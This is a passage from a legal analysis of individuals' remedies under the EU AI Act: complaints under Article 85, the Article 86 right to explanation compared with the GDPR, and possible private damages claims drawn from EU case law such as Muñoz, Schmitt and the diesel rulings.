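The tool also excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55. A novelist who believes that a provider has no proper copyright policy, or has published a misleading summary of its training data, therefore cannot use it. She cannot use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* either, because Article 89(2) reserves it for companies that build on these models. Article 85 covers any infringement of the Act, but it directs complaints to market surveillance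 authorities, which do not supervise the models. The novelist can write to the Commission, but the Act gives her no right to make a formal complaint.

### What a complaint can set in motion

The 2026 amendments strengthened complaints in one respect. Under Article 75a(2), the AI Office may use its powers on its own initiative or following an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. These powers include requesting information, inspecting premises and ordering a company to explain its system. One person's complaint can therefore be enough to start an inquiry into a very large company, though the Office decides whether to act on it.

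The Act gives national authorities more than it gives individuals. If an authority has well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement, it can ask the Office to assess it. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying whether it intends to act and, if not, why. If it acts, it must report major developments and the outcome. The Act sets no deadline for answering an individual, even one who sends the same evidence.

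A complainant might therefore do better to persuade a national authority to make the request. But the authority would have to agree, and the Act does not require it to pass on the Office's answer. If the Office opens an investigation, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty, so the complainant will eventually be able to read the result. The Office must also publish decisions to close a case for lack of grounds. Nobody has to publish anything about a complaint that never led to an investigation.

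Companies under investigation have a right of access to the Office's file, subject to the protection of business secrets. Article 75d does not mention complainants. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules on this access, which it planned to adopt by the end of the year. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies would see the file only through outside advisers. That could make it harder for an employer to identify a worker who reported it. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) still asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

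### Suing over the AI Office's inaction

Future of Life Institute's *Article 75d* reproduces a definition under which the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so a complainant would have to sue the Commission in the EU's General Court.

Article 265 of the TFEU allows a complainant to sue the Commission for failure to act. The complainant must first call on the Commission to act. If it has not defined its position within two months, the complainant has another two months to sue. But an individual can sue only if the Commission failed to adopt an act that would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually. A decision ordering a software firm to withdraw its product is addressed to the firm, so a complainant would have to show that the decision would have concerned them directly and individually.

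If the Commission replies that it does not intend to act, the reply ends the action for failure to act. The complainant could then try to have the refusal annulled under Article 263, but only if it is a decision with legal effects for them. If it is not, the complainant could be left with neither action.

EU precedents differ on what a complainant can demand from the Commission. In competition law, the Commission may set priorities, but a complainant with a legitimate interest is entitled to a final decision that they can challenge, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Guérin automobiles* (1997). However, EU competition legislation gives complainants a formal role. In *Star Fruit* (1989), a Belgian banana trader sued the Commission for not bringing proceedings against France. The Court rejected the action because the Commission had discretion over whether to bring such proceedings, and an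 individual could not force it to.

Article 75a(2) is closer to *Star Fruit*, since it gives the Office a choice and complainants no procedural role. A complainant could still argue that Article 41 of the Charter requires EU institutions to handle people's affairs within a reasonable time and to give reasons for their decisions. This argument might get her an answer, but probably not an investigation. She could instead go to the European Ombudsman, who can examine delays and unexplained silence free of charge but whose recommendations do not bind the Commission.

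### Finding an authority

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes individual complaints as "an essential contribution" to enforcement. For most of the period since the first bans took effect, many people would have had trouble finding out where to send one. Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list included single points of contact for only eight of the 27.

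As of 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both types of authority the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to oversee the notified bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Another twelve had made partial progress, such as a draft law. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

Germany was among the twelve, but its implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026. The law made the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, the central body for complaints about the Act, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The call-centre worker could send a complaint there even if another authority turned out to be responsible. Ireland instead divided supervision among 15 existing bodies, with a minister as the single point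 of contact until a new national AI office takes over. A specialised body may understand a complaint about medical software better, but the complainant has to work out which of the 15 is the "relevant" one or hope that the contact point forwards the complaint.

Denmark shows why a count of designated authorities can mislead. The Future of Life Institute listed it among the nine because a 2025 law had named three market surveillance authorities. But when the transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the Danish government had not decided who would supervise them. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that a bill on the subject had lapsed because of the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The industry association was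 also unhappy, because companies had to comply with rules on which no authority could advise them.

There seems to be no public count of Article 85 complaints yet, and a low count would prove little while the high-risk rules are postponed. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. These were its first known formal steps, and they did not concern the systems covered by its complaint tool.

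Campaigners have an established alternative in the GDPR. The Austrian organisation noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, which operates the platform Outlier, over the alleged surveillance of people who train AI systems through it (noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Surveillance is a natural subject for data protection law, so the choice does not prove that noyb thinks little of Article 85.

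## What does the right to an explanation in Article 86 give a person?

Article 86 gives people a claim against the organisation that used AI to make a decision about them, which hardly any other provision of the Act does. A complaint under Article 85, for example, goes to an authority. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an affected person can require the deployer to explain, in a clear and meaningful way, what part the AI system played and what the "main elements" of the decision were.

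Suppose a bank that uses AI to score its customers refuses a woman a €12,000 car loan. Under Article 86, the bank owes her an explanation only if her case meets several conditions.

### The conditions

The right applies only if the deployer took a decision about the person. This is easy to show when a bank runs the AI system itself and refuses someone a loan, whether an employee or a program made the decision. It is harder to show if the bank bought the score from a credit agency. The agency runs the system but refuses nobody a loan, while the bank refuses the loan but may never operate the system, so each could send the applicant to the other. Article 86 does not settle this, and a court could treat the bank as a deployer because it relies on the system's output, or treat the score as a decision by the agency.

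The right applies only if the bank took the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 is narrower and covers decisions based "mainly" on the output. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, uses the narrower wording in its summary of the right. Judges use recitals to interpret an unclear article, but a recital cannot add a condition that the article does not contain.

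The system must be a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes credit scoring, except for systems used to detect fraud. Article 86 excludes one of the annex's eight areas, critical infrastructure, where AI typically controls things like traffic or the water supply and seldom makes decisions about individuals. It also excludes Annex I systems, so a patient cannot use it to ask why the software in a medical device recommended a treatment. The deployer also owes no explanation if the provider has validly exempted its Annex III system because it poses no significant risk. The bank can't benefit from this exemption, because credit scoring profiles people.

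The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR uses almost the same phrase for automated decisions, and its recital 71 gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. A rejected job application should also qualify, but a shop's decision to show someone an advertisement for cheaper shoes would not.

Finally, the woman must consider that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view counts because the wording is "they consider", so she does not have to prove discrimination to get an explanation that might reveal it. But she should mention a right, such as equal treatment or data protection, because no fundamental right guarantees anyone a car loan, and the negotiators dropped the reference to socio-economic well-being that would have covered a purely financial complaint.

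### What the deployer must explain

To explain the role of the system, the bank has to describe how it used the score. It might have based the decision on the score alone, used the score to sort applications, or given it to an employee to check against their own judgment. The main elements of the decision are the reasons for the refusal, including any unrelated to AI. Article 86 does not require the bank to hand over the model, its source code or the input data.

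The duty falls only on the deployer, which may know little about how the system works. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the provider's instructions to include information that allows deployers to interpret the output and, where applicable, to describe the system's ability to explain it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to each output a short card that states the explanation and its limitations in terms a layperson can understand. The provider could supply these cards under Article 13, and the deployer could use them to answer a request under Article 86.

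A card about the system would give only part of the explanation. If an employee made the decision, only the employee can explain what else mattered. Deployers also need to be careful with systems built on language models, which can give fluent reasons for a ranking even when those reasons had little to do with how they produced it.

### The GDPR's right to an explanation

Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it, so its value depends heavily on the GDPR. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision reached. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR therefore contained no right to have a particular decision explained. The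 Court of Justice has since ruled for individuals in two cases about credit scores.

The Court of Justice decided case C-634/21 in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to inform the applicant would have fallen only on the lender, which did not have the information.

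In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found she was not creditworthy enough. According to Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, the judgment confirms a right to an explanation of the specific decision. The company need not disclose its algorithm, which would not be a clear enough explanation anyway, but it must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied. One suitable method is to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). The customer's score had apparently been high, so a good explanation might have exposed a mistake.

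The company had also invoked trade secrets. The Court held that in such a dispute the company must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austria could not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This part of the judgment also matters for Article 86(2), under which the right does not apply where EU or national law provides for an exception. A bank cannot rely on this merely because it prefers to keep its methods secret. A national law might, for example, let the police withhold an explanation that would reveal an investigation. But such a law must comply with EU law, and a blanket exception for trade secrets would probably fail for the same reason as the Austrian rule.

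Radtke sees no significant difference between the situations the two rights cover, and concludes that Article 86 adds little to the GDPR beyond an explanation of the AI system's role. This is convincing for fully automated decisions. But Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a limit that *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) stresses. After the SCHUFA ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the program recommends, but Article 22 does not apply if the employee really weighs the case. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" in Article 22 cases, so a court might extend it to others, but the two rulings do not do so. *Déjà vu?*, which compares the two rights in detail, concludes that Article 86 provides complementary protection.

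| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer that took the decision |
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Human involvement | None, or a human who draws strongly on the score | A human may take the decision on the basis of the output |
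| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
| Deadline and cost | Normally one month, free of charge | Not specified |
| Human review of the decision | Yes, in the main cases where the GDPR permits automated decisions | No |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Left to national law, except in AI Office cases |

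### A refusal by computer

To illustrate the difference, suppose the bank's program gives the woman 48 points, made up as follows. Scores from real models rarely break down this neatly, but a simple example makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

| Item | The woman's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 40 |
| Net monthly income, one point per €150 | €2,400 | +16 |
| Monthly repayments on other loans, minus one point per €40 | €480 | −12 |
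| Time in current job, 10 points after two years | 8 months | +2 |
| Time as a customer | 10 years | +10 |
| Unpaid bills in the last two years | One phone bill | −8 |
| Total | | 48 |

The program refuses every application below 55 points, and no employee looks at it. The phone bill belongs to someone else with the same name, but the woman doesn't know it is in her file. She asks why the bank refused her, and it replies:

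> We assessed your application using statistical methods that consider income, existing commitments and payment history, among other factors. Your score did not meet our requirements. The calculation is a trade secret.

The bank could send this letter to every customer it turns down. It contains nothing about her own case, so it falls short of what the Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An adequate reply might read:

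> A computer program refused your application, and no employee reviewed it. You scored 48 points and needed 55. You lost 8 points for an unpaid phone bill and 12 for your other loans. You received only 2 points for your time in your job, because we give the full 10 after two years. You would have qualified without the unpaid bill, with two years in your job, or with loan repayments of €200 a month or less.

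Now she can see the mistake. Without the phone bill she would have 56 points, so correcting her file would get her the loan. The Court has not required companies to disclose exact points, and the bank could leave them out as long as the reasons and alternatives remained clear.

She is entitled to this letter under the GDPR, whose Article 15(1)(h) gives her an explanation because the decision was fully automated. Under Article 86(3), the AI Act therefore adds almost nothing. She loses little, since the GDPR also sets a deadline for the explanation and gives her the right to have a person review the decision.

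### The same refusal by a loan officer

In another version, a loan officer decides every application and treats the score as advice. Last year the bank's officers approved 35 of every 100 applicants who scored below 55 and refused 20 of every 100 who scored higher. The officer refuses the woman's application because she scored 48 and because the new loan, at €260 a month, would bring her total repayments to €740, or 31% of her income, above the bank's 30% limit.

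The officers evidently do not just follow the score, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply. If they had refused 99 of every 100 applicants below 55, the woman could argue that the bank drew strongly on the score. But the Court has not set a percentage, and she does not have the bank's figures. She should therefore cite both the GDPR and the AI Act when she asks for an explanation. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), includes a model request for Article 86.

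An inadequate answer is easy to write here:

> AI only supports our staff. An experienced loan officer took the final decision after considering your overall circumstances.

Every word of this may be true, but the woman learns neither how the score influenced the officer nor which circumstances mattered. A better letter would cover both:

> A loan officer refused your application for €12,000. The officer used a score from an AI system as advice and was free to depart from it. You scored 48, and we normally look for at least 55. Without an unpaid phone bill on your file, you would have scored 56. The officer also had a reason unrelated to the AI system. With this loan, your repayments would come to €740 a month, or 31% of your income, and our limit is 30%, so a higher score alone would not have been enough. A loan of €9,000 over the same period would be within the limit.

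If the bank had explained only the score, she would have had the phone bill removed, reapplied for €12,000 and been refused again. The second reason exists only in the officer's notes, so no software for explaining AI could have found it. Article 86 covers that reason because it was a main element of the decision. The GDPR would still let her see the data the bank holds on her, including the wrong phone bill, but it would not clearly require the bank to explain how the officer reached the decision.

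This advantage depends on the words "on the basis of". If courts required the decision to rest "mainly" on the output, as recital 171 suggests, the bank could argue that its officer relied just as much on the 30% limit. Article 86 would then cover little more than cases where a human draws strongly on a score, which the GDPR already covers.

A 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets borrowers ask for an explanation whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if an officer takes the decision. They can also ask the lender to review the decision. A 2024 directive, due in national law by 2 December 2026, gives a comparable right to people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers. Article 86 applies only to the extent that these laws don't already provide a right to an explanation. It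 therefore matters most where a human decides with advice from AI and no special law applies, as with most decisions on hiring, university places and welfare benefits. One example is the job applicant whom the tool ranked 400th and a recruiter then rejected.

### If the deployer does not explain

Article 86 does not specify how quickly or in what form the supermarket chain must answer the applicant, or whether it may charge a fee. It can therefore take some time before anyone can say that the chain has broken the law.

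If the chain never answers, she can complain to the market surveillance authority, though Article 85 gives her complaint limited prospects. The authority's power to fine the chain depends on national law, because Article 86, like the duty to carry out an impact assessment, is missing from the list in Article 99(4) of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Oddly, an employer that never tells applicants it is using AI risks the higher fine, while one that tells them and then refuses to explain its decision faces only whatever penalty its country has chosen.

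The 2026 amendments closed this gap for deployers under the AI Office's supervision. Article 75c, as adopted, lets the Office impose fines at the same level for breaches outside the list. The Office could fine an AI company that built a hiring tool on its own model, used it to reject an applicant and refused to explain why, but it could not fine the supermarket chain for doing the same with a tool it had bought. Banks mostly remain under national financial supervisors even if they build their own systems, because the amendments leave many of the AI systems that financial institutions provide outside the Office's remit.

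The applicant may have more success in court. Article 86 specifies who holds the right, which organisation owes the duty and what it owes, so it fits the definition of a subjective right better than almost any other provision in the Act. It doesn't mention courts, but she can rely on the Charter's guarantee of a court remedy. National law determines which court she must go to and how much it costs. No published judgment seems to have dealt with such a claim yet.

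Even if she wins, she gets only an explanation. Article 86 gives her no right to contest the decision, have someone reconsider it or receive compensation. She needs the GDPR or another law for any of these. The bank in the earlier example would comply fully with Article 86 by writing to its customer that it had refused her because of a phone bill that was not hers.

### Does the right apply yet?

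The legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 but did not mention Article 86, and this has left its starting date unclear.

On one reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Anyone can look up credit scoring or hiring in Annex III without consulting the postponed rules. The main reason for the delay, the missing technical standards, also has little to do with whether a bank can explain why it refused a loan. Both artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and the Sozialministerium give that date, but they did so before the amendments, when the high-risk rules were due to start on the same day.

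On the other reading, nobody can use the right until 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies to decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that Article 6(2) does not apply until that date. Article 6 also contains the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. If Article 86 applied before that exemption did, deployers would have to explain decisions based on simple sorting tools now but could stop doing so 16 months later.

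Like Article 86, the duty to report serious incidents concerns high-risk systems, is in Chapter IX and has no postponement of its own. Latvijas Banka nonetheless gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date of that duty for Annex III systems. This is one authority's view of a different article, but it suggests that supervisors will tie such duties to the high-risk classification. The later date is the better reading of Article 86, though the Act does not state it explicitly.

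The dispute has less practical effect than it seems, because Article 111(2) exempts both providers and deployers of older systems from everything in the Act except the prohibitions. The exemption lasts until the system's design changes significantly. Taken literally, it excludes Article 86 for every Annex III system now in use, even if Article 86 already applies.

An applicant refused by a bank could argue that the exemption for unchanged systems should not cover Article 86. The European Parliament and Council justify the exemption in recital 39 as a way to let companies go on selling and using existing models without new requirements or certification, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning anything. But the wording is against her, because recital 39 frees unchanged systems from "any additional obligations" and Article 86(2) itself refers to the explanation as an "obligation".

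| AI system | When people can ask for an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|
| Private deployer, system first on the market or in service from 2 December 2027 | From its first use |
| Private deployer, older system with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Private deployer, older system without such a change | Never |
| Older system intended for public authorities | From 2 August 2030 at the latest, or earlier after a significant design change |

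Whether Article 86 applies to an older system will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates this with a substantial modification, which excludes changes the provider planned and documented in advance. A bank that retrains its older scoring model every year according to such a plan might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. A customer who is refused automatically could still use the GDPR, which has no exception for older systems.

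The Commission seems not to have taken a public position on the starting date or on how Article 111(2) affects the right. The AI Act Service Desk, its information service, reproduces Article 86 with a short non-binding summary that addresses neither point. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on a list of subjects, which includes the Act's relationship with other EU law but not Article 86. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are drafting joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, and the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list AI decision-making among the topics. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

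### How useful an explanation can be

BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, calls it a cornerstone of accountability under the Act. It wants guidelines that link Article 86 to Article 85, so that a consumer can first get an explanation and then complain if it points to a breach. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they think they owe no explanation.

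BEUC argues that an explanation must be good enough for people to exercise the rights it is meant to support. The Court applied this reasoning to the right to contest an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and recital 171 of the AI Act contains a similar idea. BEUC also cites the law professor Margot Kaminski, who wrote in 2019 that people need to see errors to use a right to correction, and need to see which factors counted to use a right against discrimination.

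The argument works well for the phone bill but less well for BEUC's further claim that the explanation should help consumers discover biased training data or inadequate testing. A bank often knows only what the provider's instructions say about the system, and a flaw in the training data is hard to describe as a main element of the decision to refuse one customer. Guidelines could encourage banks to disclose such problems, but they could not add a duty that the article does not contain.

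Kaminski and Malgieri, who discuss the new right in *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026), argued in earlier work on the GDPR that companies should explain automated decisions in several layers, covering the system as a whole, its effects on groups and the individual case. They expected impact assessments to provide much of the material for the first two. Article 86 requires only an explanation of the individual decision. The job applicant might learn that a career gap lowered her ranking, but not that the tool shortlists 27% of men and 22% of women. Without those figures, she cannot tell that a rule that looks neutral in her case may put women at a disadvantage.

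Some critics doubt that the right will change much. An essay published by AlgoSoc argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right and suffers from its restriction to high-risk systems. The comparison is fair for automated refusals, but it gives too little weight to cases in which a recruiter or official decides with AI advice. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reports doubts about enforcement and about whether anyone can explain complex models in terms people understand. In 2017, Edwards and Veale raised the more basic objection that most people lack the time and expertise to do much with an explanation. The woman at the bank could use hers because it contained an obvious mistake, but a letter that correctly listed six factors would have helped her less.

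*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which also uses credit scoring as its example, finds the usual technical methods for generating explanations inadequate and argues for reading "explanation" broadly. It proposes "justifiable AI" in place of explainable AI. Article 86 allows this because it requires the elements of a decision, not an account of the model's internal workings. A bank can give its reasons for refusing a loan, and a court can judge whether they are clear, even if nobody can trace every step of the calculation. Article 86 contains no exception for deployers that do not understand their own systems.

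## Can a person sue over a breach of the Act's other duties?

Under Article 86, the job applicant can get only an explanation. For compensation or a court order against the ranking tool, she would have to rely on one of the Act's other duties. But the Act has no counterpart to Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to damages for a breach.

The Act does not rule out such claims either. Article 85 leaves other judicial remedies intact, and the Court of Justice has often had to decide whether a law supports private claims that it does not mention. The applicant could argue that EU law itself requires national courts to hear her claim, because the duty would otherwise have too little effect. She could also rely on national tort law, which may treat the breach of a regulatory duty as a wrong against the people the duty protects.

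### Grapes, implants, air and cars

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2002) in *Muñoz* (C-253/00) concerned table grapes. Muñoz, a Spanish grower, sold a variety called Superior Seedless in the United Kingdom. A competitor sold the same variety there under other names, such as "Coryn", although EU regulations required the correct name on every package. Muñoz complained several times to the British inspectorate, which took no action, and then sued the competitor. The High Court found that the competitor had broken the rules but dismissed the case because it thought the rules gave producers no right to sue.

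The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the rules, which served fair competition among other aims, could not be fully effective unless a trader could enforce them against a competitor in court. Breaches are often hard to detect, so private actions supplement the work of inspectors. Anyone whose Article 85 complaint leads to no action would probably want to rely on this reasoning, but Muñoz was a competitor, not a consumer who had bought the grapes. The closest parallel under the AI Act would be a software firm that pays for careful bias testing and loses customers to a rival that skips it.

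Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in Germany in 2008. Two years later, the French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone, and she had the implants removed. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed its quality system, for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited the manufacturer eight times in about ten years, always by appointment, and had never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

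In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, First Chamber, 16 February 2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the work of the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was meant to protect patients. But it held that a directive with this aim does not necessarily give patients rights against a body that neglects its duties, especially if the directive contains no express rule on the matter. The Court left the question of TÜV Rheinland's liability to national law.

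National courts had already disagreed about this. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims in 2013, while every German court that had considered the question found it not liable. Schmitt lost her case. In 2020, however, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a health insurer's case that the rules on notified bodies protect individual patients and can support a damages claim. The medical devices directive followed much the same product-safety template as the AI Act, so this ruling is an encouraging precedent for claimants.

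In the third case, from France, a man known as JP blamed air pollution for health problems that began in 2003 and sought compensation from the state. EU directives set exact limits for nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. In *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique and Premier ministre* (2022) (C-61/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union called the resulting duties "fairly clear and precise". But it held that they pursued the general objective of protecting human health and the environment, and therefore gave individuals no right to damages from the state. *Janecek*, which lets affected residents demand an action plan against pollution, did not change this. EU legislators have since written a right to compensation into a new air quality directive.

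*JP* is about the liability of states, so it does not directly protect a software company. It matters more to the call-centre worker who complains to an authority about mood-scoring software. Even if a court orders the authority to examine her complaint, she may not be able to claim damages for the delay. But national law may be more generous, as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted.

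The strongest precedent for individuals concerns diesel cars. A man known as QB bought a Mercedes with software that reduced exhaust gas recirculation in cold weather, which increased nitrogen oxide emissions. EU law prohibits such "defeat devices" unless an exception applies. QB sued the manufacturer for his own loss as a buyer, not for harm to his health or the environment.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union supported this kind of claim. A car manufacturer must give each buyer a certificate confirming that the car met all legal requirements when it was made. The Court held that this creates a "direct link" between manufacturer and buyer, so the approval rules protect the buyer's own interests as well as the public's. Member states must therefore let buyers claim compensation if an unlawful device in the car has caused them damage.

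National law sets the amount of compensation, which must be adequate. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a range of 5% to 15% of the purchase price. In *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that official approval of a car does not necessarily mean the authority considered the device lawful, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation*. If that is true of an authority's approval, an AI provider can hardly defend itself by pointing to a CE mark it put on its own product.

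But a job applicant's position differs from a car buyer's. The software firm signs a declaration of conformity for its ranking tool and keeps the declaration for the authorities. It gives the tool and the instructions to the supermarket chain and nothing to the applicant. Any direct link is therefore much easier to find between the firm and the supermarket than between the firm and the applicant.

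### What the judgments have in common

Bauermeister and Schwamberger (2025), in *Private Enforcement im Digitalen Binnenmarkt*, attribute much of the present uncertainty to the contrast between the implant and diesel cases. Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, tries to reconcile the two. On this reading, a damages claim is required if the duty would be ineffective without one, not merely because the law aims to protect individuals. This is usually so if authorities have trouble detecting breaches, as with the grapes, or if one private party owes the duty to another, as with the car.

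Sierek concludes that EU law requires private damages claims to be available for breaches of many of the AI Act's duties, including those in Articles 5, 10 and 50 and most of those in Article 26, but not those in Article 27. National law determines who can bring such a claim, and it need not allow everyone who suffers a loss to do so. Sierek expects that breaches will often lead to claims under German tort or competition law anyway.

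There are good arguments against this conclusion. Sierek acknowledges that if a law gives authorities comprehensive powers and contains no hint of private enforcement, this suggests that member states may choose how to enforce it. The AI Act provides for inspections, product withdrawals and fines of up to 7% of turnover. Its drafting history also does little to support private claims. A 2022 draft report in Parliament proposed a recital under which people should receive compensation for damage caused by a breach, but no matching article. De Graaf and Veldt (2022), in *The AI Act and its impact on product safety, contracts and liability*, called the amendment "effectively useless from a legal point of view". The final Act contains no such recital.

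Claimants can reply that the AI Act is a regulation. In *Muñoz*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that regulations by their nature give individuals rights that national courts must protect. The implant and air quality cases concerned directives, which are addressed to member states. This may partly explain why those claimants did worse, but not fully, because the diesel ruling also relied heavily on a directive.

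### Claims under German and Dutch law

National law may give a claimant a remedy even where EU law does not require one. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently breaches a "protective law" (*Schutzgesetz*) must compensate the people it protects. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* sets out the two main conditions. The rule must serve, at least in part, to protect individuals against the violation of a specific interest, and a damages claim must fit into the liability system as a whole. The claimant must also prove that the breach caused her loss. The section matters in AI cases because German tort law otherwise rarely compensates purely financial losses, such as wages from a job the claimant did not get.

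German scholars disagree about whether Article 13 is a protective law. It requires providers to make their systems transparent enough for deployers to use them properly. According to Sierek, most scholars think it is protective, because transparency also protects the people a deployer assesses and because German law generally treats product-safety rules as protective laws. Sierek disagrees because recital 72 focuses on the deployer, and because a provider that made one careless mistake could owe compensation to an unforeseeable number of people. Sierek thinks it is enough for this duty that the deployer can sue the provider for breach of contract.

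This doesn't always work well, because the deployer and the applicant don't always have the same interests. A supermarket loses money when its ranking tool crashes, so it has a reason to sue. But it may fill its vacancies without noticing that the tool ranks men too highly, and the women who lose out have no contract with the software firm.

Sierek also worries about excessive enforcement, because companies that cannot tell what the law requires may give up lawful products if anyone can sue them. The concern is reasonable for duties that depend on vague words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". It is less convincing for an outright ban or a duty to tell applicants about an AI system, because companies usually know what these require.

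Wolters Kluwer supports private claims when providers of general-purpose models breach their duty to have a copyright policy or to publish a summary of their training content. Under Recital 107, the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, which makes them an identifiable group. According to the article, authorities also might not be able to track every breach, even with complaints. If German courts accept this reasoning, a novelist who has no formal right to complain about a misleading summary could sue the provider instead.

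Dutch law also treats the breach of a statutory duty as a possible tort. Under its "relativity" requirement, the duty must protect the claimant against the kind of damage she suffered. De Graaf and Veldt discuss a job applicant who suffers discrimination because a system lacks human oversight and sues the provider for lost income under Article 14. They think she could meet the requirement because the article expressly mentions fundamental rights, but add that she would still have to prove causation. They were writing about the 2021 proposal, but the final Article 14 also mentions fundamental rights.

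The German and Dutch tests are similar, but the scholars give different weight to the risk of unlimited liability. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, an applicant's chances may depend on where she can sue.

### How four of the Act's duties compare

The duties in Articles 10, 26 and 27 do not apply until December 2027, so no court can yet have awarded damages for breaching them. The original bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, but those debating private claims still rely on judgments about other laws.

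The call-centre worker has a strong case under Article 5. Its ban on emotion recognition at work protects an identifiable group from their own employer, and inspectors may have trouble finding software that runs inside a company. A German court could well treat the ban as a protective law.

She might not receive much money, because German law compensates non-financial harm only in limited cases, such as injury to health or a serious violation of personality rights. An order for the employer to stop using the software may help her more. German courts can grant one against a continuing breach of a protective law, even if the employer was not at fault.

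The woman whose colleague uses an app to create a nude picture of her could make a similar argument against the app's provider. The ban on such apps depends on whether the person depicted has consented, which suggests it protects her as an individual. Recital 16 preserves remedies under national law but does not settle whether those remedies include a claim based on the ban itself.

**Article 10.** Suppose the software firm launches its ranking tool in 2028 without examining the training data for bias. A rejected woman can point out that Article 10 expressly mentions discrimination. But she has no dealings with the firm, and the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative" is much less precise than the pollution limits in *JP*. Sierek includes Article 10 among the duties that require private claims, though a court could object to unlimited liability here, as under Article 13.

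Her claim could fail on causation even if the court accepts that Article 10 protects her. Suppose 1,000 women apply, and the tool shortlists 22% of them but 27% of equally qualified men. At the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 270 women instead of 220. About 50 of the 780 rejected women, or roughly one in sixteen, therefore missed the shortlist because of the gap, but the overall figures do not show which ones. If each woman must prove that bias probably kept her off the shortlist, those figures will not be enough for any of them.

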